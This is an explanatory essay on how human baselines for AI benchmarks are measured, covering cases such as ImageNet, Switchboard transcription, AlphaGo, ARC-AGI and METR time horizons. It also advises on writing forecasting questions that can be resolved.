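Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, tested two people on the contest's task of labelling a photograph in five guesses from 1,000 categories. They call both expert annotators, though their expertise was only practice with the contest's categories. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, at about one a minute. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258. Both could look at 13 example photographs of every category as they worked.

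The first annotator had an error rate of 5.1% and the second 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list, a problem that more practice would probably have fixed.

With the second annotator as the baseline, machines became superhuman in 2013, when the winning program's error rate was 11.7%. But the first annotator's 5.1% became the standard baseline. He, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) that six networks combined had an error rate of 4.94%. They believed this was the first published case of a machine surpassing humans on the test, but warned that it didn't show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, because programs still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

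The lead was 0.16 percentage points, or between two and three images in 1,500. The annotator's error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the same person could easily have scored 4.6% or 5.7% on a different 1,500 images. The result therefore doesn't show that the program was better than even this one annotator. The 3.57% error rate of the program that won the contest later in 2015 was much more convincing.

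Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated a stronger human baseline, which counted an image as correct if at least one of the two annotators had labelled it correctly. On the 204 images that both had labelled, the pair's error rate was 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The winning programs' error rates on the full test were 2.99% in 2016 and 2.25% in 2017, so machines passed the pair in 2017 if the pair's error rate on the full test would also have been 2.4%. But the 204 images seem to have been easier than average, because GoogLeNet's error rate on the full test was 6.7%. If the pair's error rate would have risen in proportion, to about 3.3%, machines passed them in 2016.

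A real pair of annotators could not be sure of achieving that score, because they would have to know which of them was right whenever they disagreed. The figure also depends on only five images, two of which Russakovsky and colleagues thought were mislabeled.

### Five labellers, five years later

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) measured human accuracy again, with different scoring. They objected that allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can guess all five without telling them apart. Allowing only one guess is too strict under the old labels, because a photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a mouse but have only one official label. Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess and counted it as correct if it matched anything in the picture.

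The five human labellers, all members of the research team, prepared much more thoroughly than the two annotators had. They trained on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. During the test they could look at 100 examples of each category. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier using nearly the same method.

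| | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on newer images |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best program | 95.5% | 89.6% |

The best program beat two of the five labellers on the original images and none on the newer ones, so whether machines had passed a typical member of the group by 2020 depends on which images are used. All five labellers were more accurate, by 3 to 9 points, than the programs of early 2015, when He and colleagues made their claim.

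Critics of the 2015 claim can fairly cite these results, but the labellers were hardly typical humans, since few people would train for weeks and then spend a median of 36 hours labelling photographs. Three labellers had also seen the test images while reviewing the programs' answers, though they then avoided the images for six months. Labellers D and E had never seen the images and still did better than the best program, though D's lead on the original set was only 0.2 points.

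The choice of categories also affects the comparison. ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog, which were harder for the labellers than for the programs. Without the dogs, labeller B's accuracy on the original images rises from 94.7% to 96.9% and the best program's from 95.5% to 96.0%, which puts labeller B ahead. On inanimate objects alone, the best labeller scored 99.1% and the best program 95.0%.

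Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, tested a large model on about 20,000 ImageNet images, using the scoring that Shankar and colleagues had introduced. The model scored 96.3%, one percentage point below labeller E, the best human labeller. A panel of five reviewers then examined all 676 of its apparent mistakes. In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what its taxis looked like and ruled that the model was right. The reviewers found that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%.

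That is above labeller E's 97.3%, but the comparison is no longer even because the panel reviewed only the model's mistakes. Some of the labeller's mistakes might also have turned out to be correct. About 40% of the model's remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories, such as mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

The answer key may be less reliable than these comparisons require. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 0.3% of the images that their first annotator checked. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled a different part of ImageNet, the 50,000 validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the images had more than one correct label. Their corrections raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for programs trained in the usual way on labelled images, and by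 5 to 6% for language models that can also process pictures. Even a gain of 1.2% is far larger than the 0.16 points by which a machine first beat the human baseline.

### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech researchers had a similar dispute, but over professional transcribers. Their main benchmark, which dates from 2000, is a set of recorded telephone calls in two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcriber gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

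For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing conversational speech. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) traced that number to a "personal communication" and could find no firmer source. Their employer, Microsoft, sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week they added the benchmark calls without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The human error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its program had matched these rates, and the revised paper of February 2017 reports 5.8% and 11.0% for the program.

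Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought 5.9% was high for a human error rate on Switchboard. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired three transcribers from another firm, chosen for the quality of their past work, and a senior colleague to check the transcripts. The transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech. After the check, their error rates were 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.1%. Saon and colleagues used the lowest as the human baseline.

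In March 2017, IBM's program had an error rate of 5.5%. It was more accurate than the Microsoft program that had "achieved human parity" a few months earlier, yet IBM reported that its program had not reached human level. In August, Microsoft reached 5.1% with an improved program, which Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*.

| Human baseline on Switchboard | Human error rate | When a program reached it |
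|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's commercial transcribers | 5.9% | October 2016 |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, after checking | 5.6% | March 2017, at 5.5% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | August 2017, at 5.1% |
| The older unsourced figure | 4% | Not by 2022, when the record was 4.3% |

Much of the gap between the two companies' baselines comes from IBM having a senior colleague check its transcribers' work and then using the best transcriber's score. Before the check, IBM's three transcribers had an average error rate of 5.7%, close to Microsoft's 5.9%. Checking lowered the average to 5.3%, and choosing the best transcriber lowered the baseline to 5.1%. IBM's transcribers could also hear each remark in context, while Microsoft's worked from short, separate clips, as Microsoft's program did.

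Microsoft's baseline suits a forecast about replacing an ordinary transcription service, because it measures what a customer would get. IBM's is better for a forecast about the limits of human ability, although three people are a small sample and a fourth might have done better. Microsoft's researchers accepted in their second paper that human performance is a range that depends on effort. Their first paper had cited error rates for a similar set of calls of about 4.1% for extremely careful transcripts and 9.6% for quick ones.

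The choice of baseline matters much more on CallHome. IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8% there, against the human error rate of 11.3% that Microsoft had measured, mainly because IBM's transcriber left out far fewer words. IBM's program had an error rate of 10.3%, which beat Microsoft's human baseline but was about 50% higher than the rate for IBM's transcriber. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

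They also explained why Switchboard is easier for machines. Of its 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the recordings that researchers use to train their programs, some in as many as eight conversations. A program may therefore have already learned a test speaker's speech patterns, an advantage the hired transcribers didn't have.

A later paper, Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel's *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2020), used yet another human baseline, an error rate of about 5.5%, and reported 5.0% for a program that ran only a second behind the speaker. That clearly beats the paper's own baseline but beats IBM's by just 0.1 points, or about 21 of the roughly 21,400 words in the Switchboard test.

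Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) wrote in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* that their latest system was practically at the limit of the benchmark. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) then showed that part of the remaining error was in the official transcripts and the scoring rules. Correcting the transcripts and changing the rules lowered the best research system's error rate to 2.3%. The humans behind the old 4% figure would presumably have scored better under the new rules as well, so the 2.3% doesn't mean the system beat them.

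### Three Go champions

In Go, the human baseline is usually a named opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. The crossing date varies by about 19 months depending on which of the three is the baseline.

That was enough to change the answer to a forecasting question. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) posted a question about Go on the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, Fan Hui, two months earlier, but DeepMind didn't announce it until 27 January 2016. That win couldn't count because the question covered only 2016. The question resolved as "yes" on 15 March, the day of AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol.

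The 131 forecasters ended up giving this a 90% chance. That is less impressive than it looks, because the question stayed open until 1 March and they had a month to take the news about Fan Hui into account.

If Adrian had asked about the top-ranked player instead, the answer based on formal matches would have been "no", since AlphaGo did not play Ke Jie in a formal match until May 2017. That answer might still have been disputed, because an anonymous account beat Ke Jie in fast online games around New Year 2017, and DeepMind then revealed that it was AlphaGo. A resolver would have had to decide whether such games counted and check the date of each one.

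The word "beat" is also ambiguous. AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol on 9 March 2016 and secured the match on 12 March, but Lee won the fourth game. A forecasting question that required a machine to win every game of a match against a player of Lee's rank or higher would not have resolved yes until AlphaGo played Ke Jie in May 2017.

### Puzzles that two people can solve

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public before releasing them in March 2025. They averaged 60%, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

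The same test sessions therefore provide two human baselines. One is the average test-taker's 60%, which machines had passed by February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had a verified score of 84.6%. The other is 100%, which the test-takers reached only as a group. It resembles the ImageNet figure for two annotators, which counted a picture as correct if either annotator got it right.

The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which guaranteed the 100% score. The rule was meant to show that every puzzle is within human ability, and it does, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve them all. Each person saw only some of the puzzles, so the study can't show what the best individual would score on the full set.

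The group's score on ARC-AGI-2 is 100%, so a machine can match it but never beat it. A forecast that a machine would be "better than humans" on the benchmark had therefore come true by February 2026 if "humans" meant the average test-taker, but it can never come true if "humans" meant the whole group.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, uses human play differently. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as on whether they finish. Under the rules at launch, the baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of actions taken by people who were playing the game for the first time. The agent's score for a level was:

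level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%, even though it completed the level. Using the second-best player as the baseline instead of the best gives some protection against a lucky run, but is still demanding. If the median person took 30 actions, they would score only 44% by the same formula. With the median person as the baseline, the agent that took 40 actions would score 56% instead of 25%.

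A machine that scores 50% on ARC-AGI-3 might therefore be better than an ordinary person, so the score doesn't mean it is half as good. Scores also depend on which software the testers allow around the agent, and that choice is disputed.

### Contests with a maximum score

The International Mathematical Olympiad is scored out of 42. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly enough for a gold medal. Machines therefore reached the baseline if it is the gold-medal threshold, but not if it is the best human, because five students had full marks.

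At the 2026 olympiad, 7 of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, so a machine could at best have tied with them. A perfect score would have beaten the other 659 contestants, or 98.9%, just short of the 99% that a forecaster might choose as a demanding but achievable threshold. A question that requires a machine to beat the best human can resolve as "yes" only in a year when no contestant has a perfect score, so it depends on how hard the problems are as well as on the machine.

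In the 2025 world final of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, teams of three had five hours and one shared computer to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11, so a machine could solve more only by solving all 12. OpenAI's system did so in September 2025, working on the same problems under a five-hour limit.

Google's system solved 10, which would have put it second. A forecast that "a machine" would beat the best team therefore came true, though it would have been wrong if it had named Google's system. OpenAI's system would have won even against the combined answers of every team in the final, because no team solved the problem that the best team missed.

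The machine solved all twelve problems and the best team solved eleven, so the machine's one-problem lead was the largest possible. If any team had also solved all twelve, it would have tied with the machine on problems solved. The contest normally breaks ties by time, so the result would then have depended on how fast the machine's hardware was.

### The public and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers. Its two human baselines are members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

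The public and superforecaster baselines are both combined forecasts. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and Karger and colleagues combined the answers. Combining forecasts usually cancels out some individual errors, so a model that matches the public's combined forecast is probably better than most members of the public. The same applies to superforecasters, so a model could beat a typical one and still lose to the group.

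The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in October 2025 that models had overtaken the public but still trailed superforecasters. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

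On the institute's figures, the public's crossing date is October 2025 at the latest, and the superforecasters' is probably about a year or more later. The interval covers more than two years, even assuming that progress continues in a straight line.

One developer has claimed an earlier date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them, and reports that it matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025. The developers ran this test themselves on a system built for forecasting, whereas the institute based its projection on the general trend among language models. The claim might count for a question about "any AI system", but it would not count for one about the models on the institute's public ranking.

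The superforecasters also gave their answers in 2024, while newer models face newer questions. To compare the two groups, the institute has to estimate how hard each set of questions was and adjust the scores. An error in that estimate could move the crossing date even if neither the models nor the superforecasters got any better.

The kind of question also matters. *AIA Forecaster* points out that ForecastBench includes questions about the ratings of professional chess players, which are of little use to someone interested in wars or elections. A machine could do well on such questions by extrapolating from past data, and its lead might not carry over to events without a long numerical record.

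A separate contest on Metaculus also uses human panels, comparing groups of about ten expert forecasters with an ensemble of the best AI systems. *AIA Forecaster* counts only 48 questions that allow a comparison between language models and people, so one or two surprising events could decide which side appears to be ahead.

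## How to measure the human baseline

Setting a human baseline too low makes machines appear to surpass humans too early, and setting it too high has the opposite effect. Many common shortcuts push the baseline in a predictable direction, so a reader who knows how researchers tested people can often tell whether a reported crossing date is more likely to be early or late.

*Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, by Wei and colleagues (2025), reviews human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), cites the review for three widespread faults: samples that are small or drawn from whoever was easy to recruit, humans and machines answering different questions, and missing estimates of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), draws heavily on the review for a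 standard on how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It also cites the review on the problem that developers may claim a score "above human average" without specifying which humans.

### Whom to test

McCaslin and colleagues point out that testers described as "experts" may have expertise that has little to do with the task, so they ask for each expert's field and experience.

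METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, has measured how much the choice of people can affect a human baseline. Its main benchmark compares AI systems with people by the time people take on tasks rather than by their scores. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks and treats their average time as the length of each task. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates, using a statistical model, that the system has a 50% chance of success.

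For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people who knew the field but had no background in the particular task. METR also tried some tasks from its own codebase, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, according to notes on the paper.

Contractors take 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to do the same job, so a forecast that machines will manage "an eight-hour task" comes true sooner if contractors are the baseline. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the forecast comes true 10 to 18 months earlier with contractors than with maintainers. Contractors are the right baseline for a forecast about hiring outside help, and maintainers are the right one for a forecast about replacing experienced staff.

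Recruitment can also push the date later. Researchers' own colleagues will probably score higher than typical adults, so using them as the baseline makes the date too late for a forecast about typical adults.

### How many people

Recruiting more testers makes the baseline depend less on who happened to be chosen. If the baseline is the average score, having too few testers makes the forecast date unreliable but not systematically early or late. If it is the best score, having too few testers makes the baseline too low and the date too early.

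*TasteVal* (2026), a test of whether AI systems have good judgement about which experiments to run, uses the best human attempt at each task as its human baseline. At least two experts attempted each task. If skill follows a bell curve, the expected best of two people is 0.56 standard deviations above the average and the expected best of three is 0.85, so a third expert raises the expected baseline and makes the task harder for an AI system to pass.

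McCaslin and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size in advance. A rough version is to require that the machine's lead over the human average be at least twice that average's standard error:

number of testers = (2 / lead)²

The formula measures the lead in standard deviations of human skill and treats the machine's score as exact. A lead of 0.5 standard deviations requires 16 testers, a lead of 0.2 requires 100, and a lead of 0.1 requires 400. A small panel is enough while machines score far below or above the baseline, but researchers need a large one around the crossing date, when a forecast is about to resolve.

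### Practice and pay

Developers work hard to get the best performance from a model, for instance by trying different instructions and tools. McCaslin and colleagues argue that people need similar support, because a badly prepared or unmotivated group sets the baseline too low. They worry that readers will then overestimate how dangerous the model is. A low baseline also makes the forecast date for crossing it too early.

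An example report, invented to show good practice, describes 15 experts who earn $200 an hour, with bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores. After the test, 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but they could reveal a group that had stopped trying.

*TasteVal* concentrated on preparing its human participants. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review of it before they started. They saw only a summary of the problem while they studied, so they could prepare for the subject but not for the exact task. Ordinary researchers may not get two days to read before they design an experiment, so a machine would probably beat them before it beat this group.

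### Tasks, tools and time

Researchers sometimes save money by giving people fewer questions than the machine gets. This can make the forecast date earlier or later, depending on whether the dropped questions are easy or hard. Letting experts answer only questions in their own field raises the baseline and delays the date. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented report, microbiologists average 71.2% in their specialism and 58.3% on another topic.

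A doubtful answer key usually makes the forecast date too early. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 paid online participants questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. They agreed only 45% of the time when judging whether a remark was supportive, so random guessing, which would score 50%, would beat this human baseline.

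Part of the disagreement may come from the format, since participants moved sliders instead of choosing an answer. Ying and colleagues also note that their advice concerns tests of humanlike thinking and may apply differently to tests of superhuman performance. But errors in the answer key lower the human score on either kind of test, and a machine that has learned the patterns in the key can pass without understanding people any better.

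Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. This makes the comparison fair, but it can leave people without tools they use every day. McCaslin and colleagues put more weight on realistic conditions, with internet access and specialist software where the job would normally involve them. Without them, the baseline is too low for a forecast about real work.

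Deciding whether to allow AI assistants is harder. *TasteVal* gave people and machines the same AI program to write their code, but did not let people use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the judgement being tested was still human. If people can use AI for everything, the baseline is the performance of a human with an assistant. It then rises whenever the assistant improves, which delays the crossing date.

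Giving people too little time also lowers their scores. When the baseline is the time people take to finish a task, it depends on whose times are counted. METR counts only people who finish the task successfully, partly because people often fail for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that the people who failed would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. If so, leaving them out makes tasks look shorter and machines look less capable, and a forecast of when machines will overtake METR's average tester gives too late a date.

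For a forecast about experts in their usual jobs, the error is in the opposite direction. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times are probably longer than these experts would need, because the testers knew much less about the surrounding project.

### Which number to report

METR averages its times with the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes two hours and the other eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary mean is five. Using ordinary means would make METR's averages about 25% longer. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would make a crossing date about six weeks earlier with the same test results.

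Measuring a high percentile takes far more people than measuring the median equally precisely. If skill follows a bell curve, a sample of 100 people gives a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations for the median and about 0.37 for the 99th percentile. Researchers would need nearly 900 people to measure the 99th percentile as precisely as they can measure the median with 100.

An uncertain baseline makes the forecast date uncertain. The 15 experts in McCaslin and colleagues' invented report score 62% on average, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A machine whose score rose 10 percentage points a year would take about two years to cross that interval.

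Ignoring uncertainty in the machines' scores tends to make the date too early. Developers test many systems, and the first score above the baseline is more likely than most to be partly due to luck.

### What to disclose

A reader can correct for these biases only if the researchers describe what they did. Wei and colleagues provide a checklist of what to describe, and McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to the work of Wei and colleagues for further guidance. The STREAM standard has two levels of credit for each part of a report.

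| Part of the report | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the machine's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How people were motivated, and how long they actually took |
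| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details supporting the reason, and the main doubts about the comparison |

STREAM assesses the reporting of a test rather than its quality. A developer who tested only two friends could still earn credit for disclosing that, but readers would at least know that the baseline was weak.

Similar details are often missing when people act as judges instead of competitors. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how language-research papers reported human ratings of long texts, reviewing 284 papers by hand and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model. Many papers did not make clear who gave the ratings or exactly what the ratings measured.

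### Educated adults or the whole world

Two proposals from 2026 would replace the vague term "human level" with a position in a population. They differ in which population they use and whether they require testing its members.

Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten abilities, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to a machine and to a sample of adults with an upper secondary education, then calculating the percentage of people the machine outperforms at each ability. A machine might beat 95% of adults at reasoning and 30% at social cognition, and their method would report these figures separately. They have not yet done this, and they say that several of the abilities still lack good tests.

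Romero and colleagues place tasks on a scale for the whole world population, including children and people with little schooling. A task's level depends on p, the share of people who would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 100,000 can do is at level 5. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from published results of school exams and reasoning tests. They give a language model each question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. The model estimates the world population's success rate, allowing for differences in age, education, language and health.

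To check the method, they had language models predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as its older members. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroups' unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. Those predictions had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Predicting the world's results from one test's participants is a larger extrapolation than either check covered.

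Machines should usually pass the median person earlier on Romero and colleagues' scale, because it covers many people whom Burnell and colleagues leave out. Burnell and colleagues' method gives a resolver real human scores to check. Romero and colleagues' method can be applied to old benchmarks without new human testing, but the baseline, and therefore the crossing date, could change with the language model used.

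Neither proposal measures the top of the human range well. Burnell and colleagues' highest example is a machine at the 99th percentile in all ten abilities. Almost no individual could match that profile. But the top 1% of adults is tens of millions of people, and the machine might lose to many of them at what they do best. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and would want further evidence before drawing conclusions from such a profile.

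Romero and colleagues' scale can represent rarer abilities, but there is little data about them. A task that one person in 1,000 can do is at level 3, but overestimating that share by 3 percentage points would put the task at level 1.5. The same error barely changes the level of a task that half of people can do. The errors may be smaller on very hard tasks, but the school exams and general reasoning tests in the data contain few tasks that could show this.

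The base also varies between abilities. Romero and colleagues estimate it at about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for handling large volumes of material. With those bases, level 5 means one person in about 3,450 for knowledge and one in 34 million for volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, which suggests that the questions meant to be hard were little harder than the easy ones. A forecast that a machine will "reach level 5" would have to specify the ability and the base. With a base of 10, the best person among eight billion would be at about level 9.9, far above the levels in the data.

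### Two people per task, and often none

Recent baselines are much less thorough than either proposal. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can build software agents for businesses, for example to check invoices or handle airline bookings. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the AI agent they were compared with.

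| Task | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent beat the stronger attempt on one task, the average of the two on three tasks, and the weaker attempt on four. A third person's attempt could easily have changed any of these counts. The agent's scores are averages of three successful builds, which overstates its performance if other builds failed. Srivastava and colleagues call the human attempts points of comparison rather than model solutions, and they deserve credit for printing both scores, which lets readers work out the result for a stricter or easier baseline.

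Most of METR's longest tasks have no measured human time. In January 2026, METR updated its benchmark and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. METR estimated the times for the other 26.

In March, METR (2026) examined the effect of errors in task lengths and found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. These errors make the best machines' time horizons look too long, because the tasks listed as longest are often ones whose length someone overestimated, and the best machines are the ones that complete them.

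One correction reduced the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 30% reduction delays a crossing date by about two months and a 60% reduction by nearly six. Both delays are shorter than the 10 to 18 month difference between contractors and maintainers, so the choice of whom to time affects a forecast more than the precision of the timing.

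### Is a good baseline worth the money?

Cost gives researchers a reasonable excuse for small samples. A co-author of METR's 2025 paper, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on human testing. The benchmark had 170 tasks at the time, about the fewest METR thought it could manage with. Testing ten experts on each of the 31 long tasks in the newer version, at eight hours per task and $200 an hour, would cost about $500,000, and some of the tasks take much longer than eight hours.

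Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) discuss the same objection in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They want researchers to test people and AI working together, which also requires recruiting people, obtaining ethical approval and waiting for results. They reply that laboratories could share testing facilities, much as medical researchers already outsource recruitment for clinical trials, and could save the most expensive studies for systems close to release. They also suggest using AI models as stand-ins for people in early tests, but warn that these probably show too little fatigue, bias and human variety. A stand-in that tires less than people do would set the baseline too high and make the forecast date too late.

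Sharing works even better for a human baseline than for a study of teamwork, because researchers must retest a team with each new AI system but can reuse a human score for years, as they did with the Atari tester's. A forecaster can also start with a small panel and plan to add people only if a machine comes close to the panel's score.

Cost also depends heavily on who is tested. Ying and colleagues paid their participants $15 an hour. At that rate, testing 1,000 ordinary adults for an hour would cost $15,000 in wages, less than the $24,000 in basic pay for the 15 experts in McCaslin and colleagues' example. Cost is therefore a weak objection to short tests of typical adults, but a strong one to long tasks that need specialists.

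McCaslin and colleagues accept cost as a reason for having no human baseline, provided the developer explains it and offers another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. They don't accept it as a reason for a developer that did test people to omit how many took part, who they were and how long they had. Reporting these details adds almost no expense once the tests are over.

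## How to write a question that can be falsified

A human baseline can settle a forecast only if the question names it. A writer can check a draft with the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the whole future. The question passes if that person could answer it without asking what the writer meant.

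"Will a machine be superhuman at Atari by the end of 2026?" is too vague to be falsified. Someone who knew every score that any person or program will ever get would still have to ask whose score the machine must beat and whether it can fall short on one of the 57 games. The word "feasible" causes the same problem in the 2016 survey question, because someone who knew everything that will happen still wouldn't know what a laboratory could have done if it had tried.

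An ordinary resolver must also be able to find the answer. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which rules out asking whether a program plays better than every living person.

### What to fix

| Detail | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Task set | The benchmark's name, version and date, and which part of it counts |
| Baseline | A number, or a named list of scores as it stood on a given day |
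| Conditions | What the machine may see and use, and whether the test waits while it thinks |
| Aggregation rule | The average to reach or the number of tasks to pass, and what a tie counts as |
| Attempts | How many runs, and whether the best, the last or the average counts |
| Tester | The developer, the benchmark's owner or an outsider |
| Evidence | A paper, an official ranking or a developer's announcement |
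| Deadline | A calendar date and time zone, for the test or for its publication |
| Changes | What happens if the owner corrects, replaces or withdraws the benchmark |

A number is the safest baseline because nobody can revise it. If the writer names a source instead, the question could be about what the source reports or about what is true. For example, the impossible Atlantis score of 2,311,815 points would count in a question about the highest published score, but not in one about the highest score a program really achieved. Metaculus assumes, according to its checklist for approving questions, that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise.

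Specifying the test conditions takes the most imagination. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast had the model play the puzzle game Portal. The game was paused while the model thought, and the model received its character's position as well as screenshots. The full recordings last about 24 hours, and the video with the pauses cut out lasts about two. Either figure could count as the machine's time in a question about whether a machine can finish Portal as quickly as a person.

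A test can take place before a question's deadline and its result become public after it, as nearly happened with AlphaGo's secret win over Fan Hui. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, allows itself up to 30 days after a model's release to publish a score. A model released in mid-December could therefore miss a 31 December deadline only because its score had not yet been published.

The tester's independence may also matter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and has exclusive access to part of it. A forecaster who wants only results on problems the developer has never seen has to state that in the criteria.

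Question writers most often forget to say how a question will resolve if the measure it relies on changes. In a survey at the start of 2025, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the organisers voided the question, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. This was fair to the forecasters, but it left the question unanswered.

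### The Atari question in three versions

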